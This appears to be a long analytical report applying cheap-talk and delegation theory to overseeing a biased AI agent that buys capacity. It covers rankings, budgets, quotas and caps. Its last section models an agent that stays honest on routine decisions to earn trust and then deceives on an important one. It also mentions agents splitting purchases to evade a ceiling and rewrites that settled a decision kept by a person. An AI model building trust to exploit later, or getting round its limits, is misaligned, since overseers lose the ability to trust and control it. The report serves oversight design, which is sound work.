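Suppose the company runs two services, payments and search, and each needs between 0 and 1 units of extra server capacity. The right amounts, θ₁ for payments and θ₂ for search, are unrelated, and every value is equally likely. The agent wants 0.3 more than the manager does for each service. With a bias that large, its advice about either service alone is uninformative, so she buys 0.5 for each and loses 0.083 per service on average, or 0.167 in total.

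Now she asks which service needs more. If she believes the answer, she expects the needier service to require 2/3 and the other 1/3, and she buys those amounts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that the agent will answer truthfully. Write H for the larger purchase and L for the smaller. What the agent gains by naming payments instead of search is

(L − θ₁ − b)² + (H − θ₂ − b)² − (H − θ₁ − b)² − (L − θ₂ − b)² = 2(H − L)(θ₁ − θ₂).

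The bias b cancels out, so however large it is, the agent gains by naming payments exactly when payments needs more capacity than the other service. The manager buys one unit in total whatever the agent says, so the agent can only move capacity from one service to the other. Like the manager, it wants the extra capacity to go where the need is greater.

The ranking reduces her loss to 0.111. Levy and Razin point out in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that the agent can also credibly report the exact gap between the two needs. If payments needs 0.4 more than search, she buys 0.7 for payments and 0.3 for search, which still adds up to one. Her loss is then 0.083, half of what it was with separate advice.

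The table compares these arrangements with delegation at b = 0.3. The comparison is worked out here and does not come from either paper.

| Arrangement | Loss on payments | Loss on search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides both, separate advice on each | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Manager decides both, agent ranks them | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Manager decides both, agent reports the gap | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
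| Agent decides payments, manager decides search | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| Agent decides payments up to the best cap, manager decides search | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.137 |
| Agent decides both up to the best cap | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| Agent decides both | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 |

### How a split destroys the comparison

If the manager delegates payments without limits and decides search herself, the agent buys θ₁ + 0.3 for payments whatever it tells her. Its message affects only the search purchase, where it wants more, so it always says that search needs more. She learns nothing from the message, and her loss of 0.173 is slightly larger than if she had ignored the agent and made both decisions herself.

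The gain Alonso finds from splitting decisions depends on the decisions being complements, but here neither purchase affects the value of the other. The agent's advice was honest only because asking for more on search meant getting less on payments. Once the agent controls payments, it no longer faces that tradeoff and loses its reason to be honest about search.

A cap does not rescue the split. Looking at payments alone, the manager might delegate that purchase with a cap, because doing so beats deciding without advice. She would end up with a total of 0.137, when she could have had 0.111 by keeping both and asking for a ranking. Capping both purchases does slightly better than the ranking, at 0.108, but worse than hearing the gap. It also requires her to stick to the caps, whereas she can use a ranking without committing to anything. (Committing to a fixed total and letting the agent divide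 it gives the same result as hearing the gap.)

The comparison is less useful when the agent's bias is small. If b is below 0.25, she does better by delegating both purchases with the best cap than by hearing the gap. At b = 0.1, she would lose only 0.020 by delegating both without a cap.

### Longer lists

Rankings become more informative as the list gets longer. Suppose the manager keeps N similar decisions and the agent ranks them all. If the needs are independent and uniformly distributed, her average loss per decision is 1/(6(N + 1)), as calculated for this report. That is 0.056 for two decisions, 0.028 for five and 0.008 for twenty. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that with enough independent decisions, a complete ranking is almost as good as knowing everything.

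Delegation doesn't improve in this way, since the principal loses b² on each decision however many there are. At b = 0.1, ranking beats unlimited delegation once the list has at least 16 decisions. Dessein's finding that a principal should delegate to an agent with a small bias can therefore fail for a long list of similar decisions.

A ranking doesn't show the overall level of need. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a stock analyst who can credibly rank stocks but can't credibly report where the whole market is heading. If traffic has doubled across the company, all twenty services need more servers, but their ranking may be the same as last month's.

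An agent may also prefer to give only part of the ranking. In another of their examples, an employer hires any student whose expected quality is above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. A professor wants every student hired but gains more when a better student is hired. If the professor ranks three students completely, the employer expects qualities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and hires only the first. If the professor names the best two without ordering them, the employer expects 0.625 from each and hires both. In a very large class, the professor can get 80% of the students hired this way, though only 40% are above 0.6. A manager who approves or rejects requests has the same problem when an agent sorts them into "recommended" and "not recommended".

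### When the two decisions are not alike

The bias cancels out only if it is the same on both decisions and both matter equally to the agent. If it is 0.4 on payments and 0.3 on search, the agent would name payments too often, but the manager can allow for that when she interprets its answer. In the equilibrium that Chakraborty and Harbaugh derive, the agent names payments unless search needs at least 0.255 more. The manager's loss is then 0.118, slightly above the 0.111 for equal biases.

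A much larger bias on one decision can even help the manager learn about the other. In one of their cases, the agent's bias is 1 on the first decision and 0.25 on the second, the point at which advice on the second alone stops conveying any information. When the agent speaks up for the second, the manager raises it from 0.11 to 0.61 and cuts the first from 0.54 to 0.49. That small cut matters enough to the agent that it speaks up only when the second need is real. The manager's loss on the second decision falls by half.

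Differences in how much the agent cares about each decision are harder to overcome. With a bias of 0.5 on both decisions, the comparison remains credible as long as neither matters to the agent more than three times as much as the other. With a bias of 1, the limit is 5/3. Levy and Razin prove that if the agent weights the decisions differently at all, a large enough bias ends all communication in this example. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that for any given bias, a small enough difference in weights leaves the comparison credible. The two results are consistent, and which one matters in practice depends on the size of the difference relative to the bias.

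### When news about one decision affects another

So far the needs have been unrelated. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows what can go wrong when they are related. Suppose the manager decides on servers, where the agent's bias is 1, and on support staff, where the agent has no bias. If the two needs are unrelated, the agent tells her the truth about staffing.

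But traffic affects both server and staffing needs. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the two needs are the same number, and otherwise they are unrelated. If the manager believes a report that the staffing need is 0.7, she also raises her estimate for servers from 0.5 to 0.6. When both needs are really 0.5, the agent would do best to report a staffing need of 0.9. Its goals for staffing match hers, but it can't tell her about staffing without also influencing the server purchase. (The numbers are this report's own illustration.)

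If the agent has a very large bias toward buying servers, only the effect on servers matters to it. It will send whichever message leads the manager to buy the most servers, so two different messages can both be credible only if they lead to the same purchase. When a higher staffing need always suggests a higher server need, no two messages meet that condition, and the manager learns nothing about either need. Telling the agent to talk only about staffing doesn't help, because the manager would still infer the server need from what it says.

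### A second adviser

A second agent can remove this problem if its goals differ from the first agent's. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when two or more advisers report on a decision with several dimensions, full revelation of their information is generally possible, however large the conflicts of interest.

In the payments and search example, the first agent wants 0.3 more on both, while the second wants 0.3 more on payments and 0.3 less on search. The manager asks the first agent for the gap between the two needs and the second for their total. The first can't gain by misreporting the gap, because the manager takes the total from the second. The second can't gain by misreporting the total, because a higher total would raise both purchases equally and the second agent's two biases cancel out. If the manager hears a gap of 0.4 and a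 total of 1.2, she buys 0.8 for payments and 0.4 for search, which exactly matches the two needs.

Each agent's report is harmless only because the manager already knows the rest from the other agent. Levy and Razin note that this depends on both agents knowing exactly the same facts. If one is slightly wrong, the reports may be inconsistent. For example, a gap of 0.6 and a total of 1.8 would mean that payments needs 1.2, which is impossible, and the manager couldn't tell which agent was wrong.

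In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a simplified version with people, using two dimensions with two possible states each. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. The amount depended on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on some dimension, and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

### Agents that want the same thing whatever the facts

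An agent might want as many servers as possible for each of two services, regardless of how many they need. If it advises on only one service, it can't say anything credible about what that service needs. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) proves that when the agent advises on both, it can always make some credible comparison between them, even if it strongly favours one.

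In the geometric argument, all possible pairs of needs form a square, and a straight line through the middle cuts it in two. The agent says which side of the line the true pair is on, and the manager buys the average of that side. Turning the line through half a circle makes the two sides swap places. So if the agent preferred the purchases from one side at the start, it must prefer those from the other at the end. At some angle in between, it likes both equally and has no reason to lie.

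For example, suppose a unit of capacity for payments is worth four times as much to the agent as a unit for search. At the appropriate angle, if the agent recommends payments, the manager raises her payments purchase only from 0.5 to 0.56 and cuts her search purchase from 0.5 to 0.26. If it recommends search, she raises search to 0.74 and cuts payments to 0.44. She learns little about payments, but her loss on search falls from 0.083 to 0.026.

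I find this weaker than the earlier result because an agent that likes both outcomes equally has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. The manager must also know how strongly the agent favours payments to find the correct angle. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication is still possible when there is a small chance that she is wrong about the agent's preferences.

Their paper also softens Levy and Razin's negative result. If the agent's loss is the plain distance between what it wants and what it gets, then as its bias grows, it behaves more like an agent that always wants the same thing, and its gain from lying in these comparisons shrinks towards zero. A very biased agent may still gain from lying, but the gain could be too small to matter.

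An agent of this kind can also become credible by making its favourite message less informative. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes this as degrading self-serving information. Suppose only one of two suppliers is good, A and B are equally likely to be the good one, and the manager will buy from a supplier only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The agent gets 3 if she buys from A, 1 if she buys from B and nothing otherwise. It can't credibly name the good supplier, because it would always name A.

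But suppose the agent names A whenever A is good and also in a third of the cases where B is good. On hearing "A", she is exactly 75% sure that A is good, so she is willing either to buy or not. If she buys a third of the time, the agent expects 1 from naming A, the same as from naming B, and has no reason to deviate. Without advice she would have bought nothing. She now learns for certain that B is good in two thirds of the cases where it is.

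### One message with two readers

The decisions may also belong to different people. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies an informed sender who can talk to two listeners, either privately or together. There are two possible states, and each listener chooses between two actions. In private, the sender is honest with a listener only if, in both states, having the truth believed is at least as good for the sender as having a lie believed. In public, the same condition applies to the sum of the sender's payoffs from the two listeners.

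Suppose that, in either state, the sender gains 3 by telling the finance director the truth and loses 1 by telling the head of engineering the truth. In private, the sender is honest only with the finance director. In public, it gains 2 overall by telling the truth, so the head of engineering gets honest information too. If telling the head of engineering the truth lost the sender 4 instead, a public statement would be worthless to both, and the finance director would be worse off than with private advice. Farrell and Gibbons call the first case discipline and the second subversion.

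Two listeners can also keep the sender honest with each other. A company wants to look profitable to the agencies that rate its bonds and unprofitable to the union that negotiates its workers' wages. Neither can believe what the company says in private, but a single public statement may be credible because a lie that helps the company with one listener hurts it with the other. A sender that would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public.

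Koessler and Martimort (2008), in *Multidimensional communication mechanisms*, find the same two effects when the state can take any value between 0 and 1. The effects can be calculated for two managers who rely on the same traffic forecast and each buy capacity separately. If the agent has a bias of 0.1 towards one manager's decision and 0.5 towards the other's, a joint report is only as credible as one from an agent with the average bias, 0.3, so it conveys no information. The first manager's loss rises from 0.031 with private advice to 0.083. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, they average to zero, and both managers get an exact forecast that neither could have got alone.

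But the sender doesn't always want to be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the boss reveals the choice, the other employee may leave. A boss who wants both to stay may prefer to say nothing, even if an honest announcement would be credible.

### How an AI agent might present its recommendations

None of these papers studies AI agents, so the suggestions here are inferred from their models. The first is to have the agent rank similar requests instead of sending them one at a time. An agent biased toward more capacity everywhere can mark each separate request as urgent. If the manager collects a week's requests and asks for them in order of need, the agent has to place some of them last. The requests should be of the same kind, since the agent is more likely to have similar biases on two server purchases than on a server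 purchase and a release date. Collecting requests also delays decisions, and some will be too urgent to wait a week.

She should probably ask for a complete ranking, or for the size of the gaps between items, instead of a list of recommended items. Otherwise, an agent that wants as many approvals as possible could group weak requests with strong ones, as the professor does. She also has to keep the total budget from depending on how the agent describes the list. If a more alarming list gets a larger budget, the agent has a reason to exaggerate again.

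Before she delegates one item from such a list, she should check whether she has been relying on comparing it with the others. The agent may have given sensible advice about the payments servers only because she was deciding about search at the same time, so that advice doesn't show that she can safely hand the servers over.

A second agent is worth having if its bias differs from the first one's. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions would probably have the same bias. In the example above, both copies could be trusted about the gap between payments and search, but not about the total. An agent whose instructions reward saving money might supply the missing information about the total, provided it reads the same logs.

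An agent's candor may also depend on who else reads its recommendation. An agent that writes one report for both the engineers and the finance department could be more or less candid than one that writes to each separately, depending on how its biases towards them combine. If the manager suspects that the other readers are making the report less candid, she can ask for a private one and compare the two.

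Comparing reports may be useful even when the agent doesn't report strategically. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly just added their bias to the state, so a manager who doesn't know the bias can still cancel it by subtracting one report from another, provided the bias is the same on both. If such a model reports 0.9 for payments and 0.5 for search, the true gap is 0.4. She would lose 0.083 on average by buying 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0.180 if she took both reports at face value and the bias was 0.3. Their experiment involved only one decision at a time, so it doesn't show whether the models would apply the same bias to both.

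## Budgets, rankings and quotas across delegated decisions

The agent can rank two needs honestly, even if the manager hasn't committed to a rule, because asking for more on one means getting less on the other. If she can commit to a rule, she can delegate the decisions themselves and still make the agent give up something on one to get more on another. For instance, she might limit how often it calls a task urgent, or give it one budget for all its purchases.

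### Quotas

Suppose the agent labels each task urgent or routine, the company does the tasks labeled urgent the same day, and one task in five is really urgent. An agent whose goal is to get everything done quickly will label every task urgent. If the manager requires it to label exactly 20 of every 100 tasks urgent, it will choose the tasks that gain most from speed, which are the ones she would choose.

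Some labels will still be wrong, because the number of urgent tasks isn't always 20. If each task's urgency is independent of the others', the quota forces wrong labels on about 10% of tasks when it covers 10 tasks, 3% when it covers 100, and 1% when it covers 1,000.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, two people vote on a proposal, and each may care about it a little or a lot. If they disagree, both will claim to care a lot. If they vote on two proposals and each may claim to care a lot about only one, each has a reason to pick the right one. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that as the number of similar decisions grows, the parties can do no better than to report as truthfully as their quotas allow, and the share of wrong decisions falls to zero. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel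 (2022), in a *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosen one bound in the paper and confirm that the theorem holds.)

The theorem requires independent decisions with known frequencies. If an outage made half of the 100 tasks urgent, the agent would have to label 30 of the urgent ones routine. The rule that turns reports into decisions must also be efficient, meaning no other rule would make one party better off on average without making another worse off. Otherwise a party might gain by swapping its reports on two decisions.

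### When the manager doesn't know what the agent wants

The manager may know roughly how often each need arises but have little idea of the agent's bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looks for the rule that gives the manager the best result if the agent turns out to be the worst she might have.

If the principal knows only that the agent, like her, wants higher actions in higher states, the best rule is a ranking. She fixes a list of actions in advance, and the agent matches them to the decisions. A school does this when it tells a teacher to give an A to the top 10% of students and an A− to the next 15%. Harsh and lenient teachers will both give the best grades to the best students.

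For two uniform needs, the listed purchases are 1/3 and 2/3, the same amounts the manager buys when she hears a ranking but has made no commitment. Frankel adds that a more flexible rule cannot give her a better guarantee. If a rule lets the agent influence the list, some possible agent will ignore the facts, for example by always choosing the list with the highest total.

She can allow more freedom if she knows that the agent adds the same amount b to every decision, even if she doesn't know how large b is or whether it is positive. The agent's payoff on one decision is

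−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − 2bθ − b².

The first term is the manager's own payoff, and the agent can't affect the last two. So over several decisions, the agent's bias affects its choices only through 2b times the total of its actions. If the manager fixes that total, the agent divides it exactly as she would. A company does this when it gives a supervisor $150,000 for bonuses and lets the supervisor decide who gets what.

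A fixed total doesn't help against an agent that exaggerates differences between cases, or one that likes to treat every case alike, such as a teacher who gives everyone a B. Frankel shows that for agents like these, the principal should fix both the total and the spread of the actions.

### Tasks that arrive one at a time

An AI agent often has to finish one task before it sees the next, so it can't rank its tasks the way a teacher can rank exams after seeing them all. Frankel instead gives the agent a list of actions, and the agent picks one for each task, using each action once. A budget still works, but the agent has to guess how much of it later tasks will need.

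The table gives the share of the possible gain that each rule achieves for uniform needs. Deciding without information counts as 0% and deciding with full information as 100%.

| Rule | Number of tasks | Agent sees all tasks first | Tasks arrive one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 2 | 33% | 19% |
| Fixed list of actions | 3 | 50% | 31% |
| Fixed total | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Fixed total | 3 | 67% | 39% |

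With two tasks and a total budget of 1, an agent that sees a first need of 0.8 buys 0.65, leaving 0.35 for the second task, however much that task needs. The manager loses 0.125 on average, compared with 0.083 if the agent had seen both needs before buying.

From Frankel's rule for the agent's choices, her average loss per task over N tasks works out at

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/(12N).

This is 0.024 for ten tasks and 0.004 for a hundred, if the agent can go outside the 0-to-1 scale when necessary. At b = 0.1, a fixed total beats unlimited freedom when there are at least nine tasks if the agent sees them together, or at least 35 if they arrive one at a time.

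Losses are largest on the last tasks, because all the earlier errors accumulate there. With ten tasks, the loss on the tenth averages 0.129, more than the 0.083 the manager would lose by buying 0.5 without any information. She will be tempted to top up the budget near the end. But if the agent expects a top-up, spending more on early tasks no longer means having less for later ones, so the budget stops restraining it.

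The agent and the manager may also disagree about when to use a scarce option. Suppose the agent can mark only one of two tasks urgent, and the first is of middling importance. The manager might want to save the label in case the second matters more, while the agent would rather use it now. They can disagree even if they would rank any two known tasks the same way. Frankel shows that this disagreement doesn't arise with squared losses like those used here.

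### A cap on the total

If the manager knows that the agent is biased toward spending too much, she can cap the total instead of fixing it. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) studies caps on a weighted average of the agent's actions. These caps can be exactly optimal when the agent's biases are constant, and with many independent decisions they bring the manager close to the result she would get with full information.

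For the two services at b = 0.3, the manager loses 0.108 with separate caps of 0.7 and 0.083 with the sum fixed at 1, as before. (These figures and the table below are worked out here.)

At this bias, capping the sum at 1.09 works better than fixing it, which forces the company to buy one unit even when neither service needs much. The cap lowers her loss to 0.073. Left alone, the agent would spend 0.6 more than the combined need, so it stays below the cap when that need is under 0.49.

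| Bias b | No limits | Best separate caps | Sum fixed at 1 | Best cap on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Separate caps are slightly better when the bias b is below about 0.15, because only purchases near the top of the scale are then worth capping, and two independent needs are rarely both near the top.

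The September 2026 version of Kleiner's paper finds the best rule of any kind for this problem. When the bias is large, the best rule fixes the sum. When the bias is small, the best set of permitted pairs has a curved edge and isn't convex, so the manager may allow two pairs of purchases but forbid their average. Neither separate caps nor a cap on the sum has this shape. A company is unlikely to write down such a rule, but it shows that simple caps don't achieve all the possible gain.

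If the agent's bias differs between purchases, the manager should weight each purchase by the agent's bias on it. With a bias of 0.3 on payments and 0.1 on search, a unit for payments should use three times as much of the budget as a unit for search. If she fixes this weighted total at its expected level, she again loses 0.083. If she fixes the unweighted total instead, the agent moves 0.1 from search to payments in every state, and her loss rises to 0.103.

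A cap on the sum requires the manager to commit to leaving the purchases alone when the agent spends less than the cap. When the agent spends the whole 1.09, she has no reason to change the amount, because 1.09 is also her best estimate of the combined need in those cases. When it spends only 0.9, she can infer that the combined need is 0.3, and she would like to cut the purchases. If she does, the agent will learn to spend up to the cap every time.

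### Making larger requests less attractive

Sometimes the right choice in both decisions depends on the same fact. Suppose that payments and search both need capacity equal to the same traffic forecast θ, and that the agent is biased toward buying 0.1 too much for payments and 0.3 too much for search. With the best separate caps, the manager loses 0.063. If she instead requires the agent to buy the same amount for both, with a cap of 0.8 on each, it buys θ + 0.2 for each until it reaches the cap, and her loss falls to 0.059.

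The manager can do better by letting the gap between the purchases depend on how much the agent asks for. Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, show that the principal can use this gap to get more information from the agent. The manager wants no gap, while the agent wants 0.2 more for search than for payments. If larger requests come with a gap that suits the agent less, the agent has less reason to overstate traffic. For the largest requests, search even gets less than payments, which neither the manager nor the agent wants.

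Under the best rule, the agent never gets exactly what it wants, but the purchases always respond to what it knows. With a single decision, the best cap instead makes the agent choose the same amount in all the highest states. Koessler and Martimort find that delegation always benefits the principal if the two biases differ. In their earlier working version, they show that a simple rule like the equal purchases above does nearly as well as the best one when the biases are close together.

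Kleiner finds that the principal may even want to randomise a decision on which she and the agent agree. This harms both of them, but if she makes it a condition of granting a larger request on a disputed decision, an agent with a real need will accept it, while one that is exaggerating may not.

### Why limit spending that nobody disputes

*Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti, 2015) gives a more practical reason to restrict a decision on which both parties agree. Galperti considers an agent who divides a fixed amount among several uses and undervalues only one. His main example is a person who saves too little but knows how to divide the rest of their income among goods. Another example is a manager who spends too little on research but knows which products need advertising.

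Suppose an AI agent has 100 hours of computing to divide among speeding up payments, speeding up search, and running security checks. It agrees with the manager about payments and search but undervalues security. The manager could set a minimum number of hours for security. If the agent is only slightly biased, that minimum has to be low, because in some weeks payments and search both need a lot of work. In a week when only payments needs a lot of work, the agent stays above the minimum but still does too few security checks.

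A cap on the time the agent spends on payments can help in that week. Suppose the last hour on payments or search is worth 10 to the manager, and another hour on security would be worth 12. If the cap takes one hour away from payments and the agent divides it equally between search and security, she loses 10 and gains 11 (5 from search and 6 from security). A tighter cap would eventually do more harm than good, because the last hour on payments becomes more valuable as the agent spends less time on them.

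When the agent is strongly biased, the manager should set the minimum for security high enough that caps are unnecessary. The agent then spends only the minimum on security, so a cap on payments would just move hours to search, and the manager would gain nothing. Galperti proves that the best combination of caps and minimums always includes caps on particular uses when the bias is weak enough, and consists of only the minimum when the bias is strong enough. The published version, *A theory of personal budgeting* (2019), states conditions on how the uses relate to one another, including that they are suitable substitutes.

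In this model, detailed limits suit an agent that is nearly aligned, so a company that sets many of them does not necessarily distrust its agent. These limits help only if the agent knows something about which undisputed use is more valuable. If it knows only how urgent security is compared with everything else, a minimum for security is usually enough.

### When separate rules are just as good

All these gains depend on what the manager knows about the needs. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, consider a principal who knows the agent's preferences but not how likely each state is, or how the states of different decisions are related. She wants the rule with the smallest possible loss in the worst case. They prove that she can do no better than to treat each decision separately, under these conditions:

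- The decisions are separable, and both parties have squared losses.
- The bias on each decision either never falls or never rises as the state increases, and it is zero in at most one state.
- The decisions pose the same problem, apart from a relabelling of the states and a rescaling of the actions. If the biases are constant and the principal wants θ on each decision, they must be equally large, though they may point in opposite directions.

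The proof uses a case in which the needs always rise and fall together. A fixed total helps when the agent knows which need is greater, but in this case neither is greater. If both services need 1 and the sum is fixed at 1, each gets 0.5 and the manager loses 0.5. When b = 0.3, separate caps of 0.7 limit her loss to at most 0.18, as does a cap of 1.4 on the sum.

The best separate rule improves the guarantee to 0.163 by answering some requests with a lottery. The agent dislikes the uncertainty, so the manager can keep the average purchase below what the agent wants without giving it a reason to misreport. The improvement is small, and few companies would use a lottery to decide server purchases.

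Frankel also has the principal plan for the worst case but concludes that the principal should link decisions. Frankel's principal knows how the needs are distributed but not what the agent wants, while the reverse is true in *Prior-Free Delegation*. McGovern and colleagues note that linking might still help if the decisions differ in ways their conditions exclude, such as when the agent is more biased on one than another.

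A manager with months of records knows more than the principal in the theory, but needs that move together are a realistic danger. A general surge in traffic, for example, could raise every service's needs at once. If the two needs are uniformly distributed with correlation ρ, fixing their sum loses 0.083 × (1 + ρ), as calculated here. At b = 0.3, this is worse than separate caps once ρ exceeds about 0.3.

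### One budget for an AI agent, or a limit on each task

A company that lets an AI agent buy capacity for twenty services could set a limit for each service or one budget for all of them. A single budget suits an agent with a moderate or large bias that is similar across services, provided the services' needs are largely unrelated. To set a fixed total, the manager needs to know the average need but not the exact size of the bias. If traffic moves all the needs together, she can let the budget rise with traffic, as long as she measures traffic with a meter the agent doesn't control.

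She should let the agent see as many requests as possible before it spends anything. If twenty tasks arrive one at a time under a single fixed budget, the average loss per task is 0.015. If she divides them into four groups of five, each with its own budget, the loss rises to 0.038, but it drops to 0.017 if the agent sees all five tasks in a group together. Collecting requests for a few days may therefore work nearly as well as a much longer budget period, and it puts less money at risk at any one time.

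The models assume that the agent plans ahead. An agent that treats each task as the only one may spend most of a monthly budget in the first week. The manager can test for this by giving the agent the same early task, varying how many tasks are still to come, and checking whether it spends less when there are more.

Limits on each task protect against mistakes better than a budget does. In these models the agent never misjudges a need, but a real agent could spend a whole month's budget on one wrong purchase. The manager can combine a budget with a ceiling on each purchase, set well above normal needs so that it rarely blocks sensible choices. A ceiling alone is easier to get around, because the agent can split one large purchase into several small ones.

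The budget should also cover everything the agent can use to get the same result. If an agent rewarded for speed has a budget for servers but can rewrite code freely, it may rewrite more code than the manager wants. She could count both against one budget, giving more weight to whichever the agent overuses more.

A budget that limits an agent's changes can protect the decisions a person has kept for herself. In the earlier example, ten small rewrites together settled the choice of database supplier, which was hers to make. A limit on how many rewrites may depend on one supplier would have prevented this, but a limit on the size of each rewrite would not. The budget should be a maximum, not a quota, because an agent that must make two such changes will make them even when neither is useful.

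## When the agent's biases on different decisions are related

Suppose the agent has rewritten code and run tests within its budget for a year, and the manager has found nothing wrong. Whether she can now trust its advice on releases and server purchases depends on how closely its bias on routine decisions is related to its bias on important ones. It also depends on whether the agent has a reason to behave well only while little is at stake.

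### What a clean record reveals

Let b₁ be the agent's bias on routine decisions and b₂ its bias on important ones. The manager knows neither. At first she treats them as jointly normal with correlation ρ, so each follows a bell curve and learning one shifts her estimate of the other in proportion. Both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. (The calculation is made here.)

Even if the record reveals b₁ exactly, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of b₂ remains, which is 75% at ρ = 0.5 and 19% at ρ = 0.9.

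A longer record can't reduce the remaining variance of b₂ below that share. Suppose each routine decision shows b₁ plus an unrelated error with the same variance as b₁. At ρ = 0.5, one decision leaves 88% of the variance of b₂, ten leave 77%, and a thousand leave 75%.

Before she sees any record, the manager would lose 0.090 on average by delegating the important decision. If the record shows no bias on routine work, the average loss falls to 0.068 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.017 at ρ = 0.9. In the earlier example about stakes, her own review left an error of 0.02. If we ignore the cost of that review, a clean record justifies delegating only if ρ is above about 0.88.

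A record of biased decisions can be just as useful for interpreting advice. If the agent adds 0.3 to every routine choice and ρ is 0.9, she should expect it to add 0.27 to the important one. She would still lose 0.090 by delegating that choice. But if the agent advises her by reporting the state plus its bias, as the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues mostly did, she can subtract 0.27 from the advice and lose only 0.017.

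She can't learn ρ from one agent's record because estimating it requires comparing agents. Suppose she has seen 20 different agents make both kinds of decision and finds a correlation of 0.5 between their biases. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so a perfect record on one kind of decision might leave 40% of the uncertainty about an agent's bias on the other, or nearly all of it.

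Biases may also vary more on important decisions, where an agent can have stronger reasons to slant its choice. If the standard deviation of b₂ is 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, her expected loss from delegating after a clean record is still 0.27, over three times what she would lose by buying 0.5 without any information.

### An agent that behaves until it matters

So far the agent has acted on its bias every time. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies people who can prove their reliability only through their actions and may build a reputation to exploit it later. The adviser is either a "friend" who wants what the principal wants or an "enemy" who wants the opposite. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, note that even enemies may tell the truth in this model to look like friends.

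A small example, worked out for this report, has the same structure. The agent advises a manager on a routine decision and then on an important one. The right answer to each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the manager can choose any number from 0 to 1. Her loss is the squared error times the decision's weight, which is 1 for the routine decision. The agent is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. At the start, she is 70% sure that the agent is a friend. She learns the right answer after each decision, so she catches every lie.

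If she has caught the agent lying, she ignores its advice on the important decision and chooses 0.5. The enemy then gains 0.25 times that decision's weight. If the agent has told the truth and she is still 70% sure its advice is true, she chooses 0.7 when it says "1" and 0.3 when it says "0". An enemy that lies now gains 0.49 times the weight.

By answering honestly on the routine decision, the enemy therefore gains an extra 0.24 times the weight of the important one. It gives up at most 1, which is what it would gain by lying to a manager who believed it completely. If the important decision has more than about 4.2 times the weight of the routine one, every enemy tells the truth at first.

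| Weight of the important decision | Enemies that lie on the routine decision | Her confidence in the agent after an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 79% |
| 3 | 18% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 70% |

The record is least informative when the manager most needs it. At a weight of 5, an honest answer does not make her any more confident.

An enemy gives up more by staying honest when there are many routine decisions, since an exposed enemy still gains 0.25 on each one while an honest enemy gains nothing. With twenty routine decisions, every enemy stays honest throughout only if the important decision has at least about 24 times the weight of each routine one. A release could easily matter that much more than the wording of an error message.

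Suppose the important decision has a weight of 30. After twenty honest answers on routine decisions, the manager should still be only 70% confident that the agent's advice on the important one is right. If she hedges accordingly, she loses 6.3 on average on that decision, compared with 7.5 if she ignores the advice. But if she takes the record as proof and follows the advice exactly, she loses 9.0. Giving the agent authority over the important decision because its routine record is spotless can therefore leave her worse off than having no adviser.

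The argument holds only if the enemy knows that a more important decision is coming and cares about it. The manager must also be able to catch lies on routine decisions, since otherwise the enemy has no reason to tell the truth. Finally, she must trust the agent fairly well from the start. If she is only 40% confident and the important decision has a weight of 10, then 44% of enemies lie right away, and an honest answer raises her confidence to 54%.

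The example also ends with the important decision. An agent that expects many more decisions of the same size might stay honest. Best and Quigley describe a construction firm that proposes projects to a series of mayors. A third of the projects are good for the city. If the mayors ignore the firm forever after one lie, it stays honest as long as it values each future project at more than 75% of the one before. By the same calculation, that percentage must be above 97% for the firm to stay honest about a single project worth ten times as much as the others.

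### Whether people fall for it

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested a game like Sobel's. A sender advised a receiver over twenty rounds, and the receiver learned after each round whether the advice had been true. In the main version, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other, and 20% of senders were computer programs that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver chose badly.

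About a quarter of the time, human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with the 14% or so that the standard theory predicts for the main version. The theory also predicts that people use this tactic more when the fifth round counts for more, but they used it about equally often when the fifth round's weight was ten. The tactic earned more than the other strategies because most receivers didn't become cautious in the fifth round.

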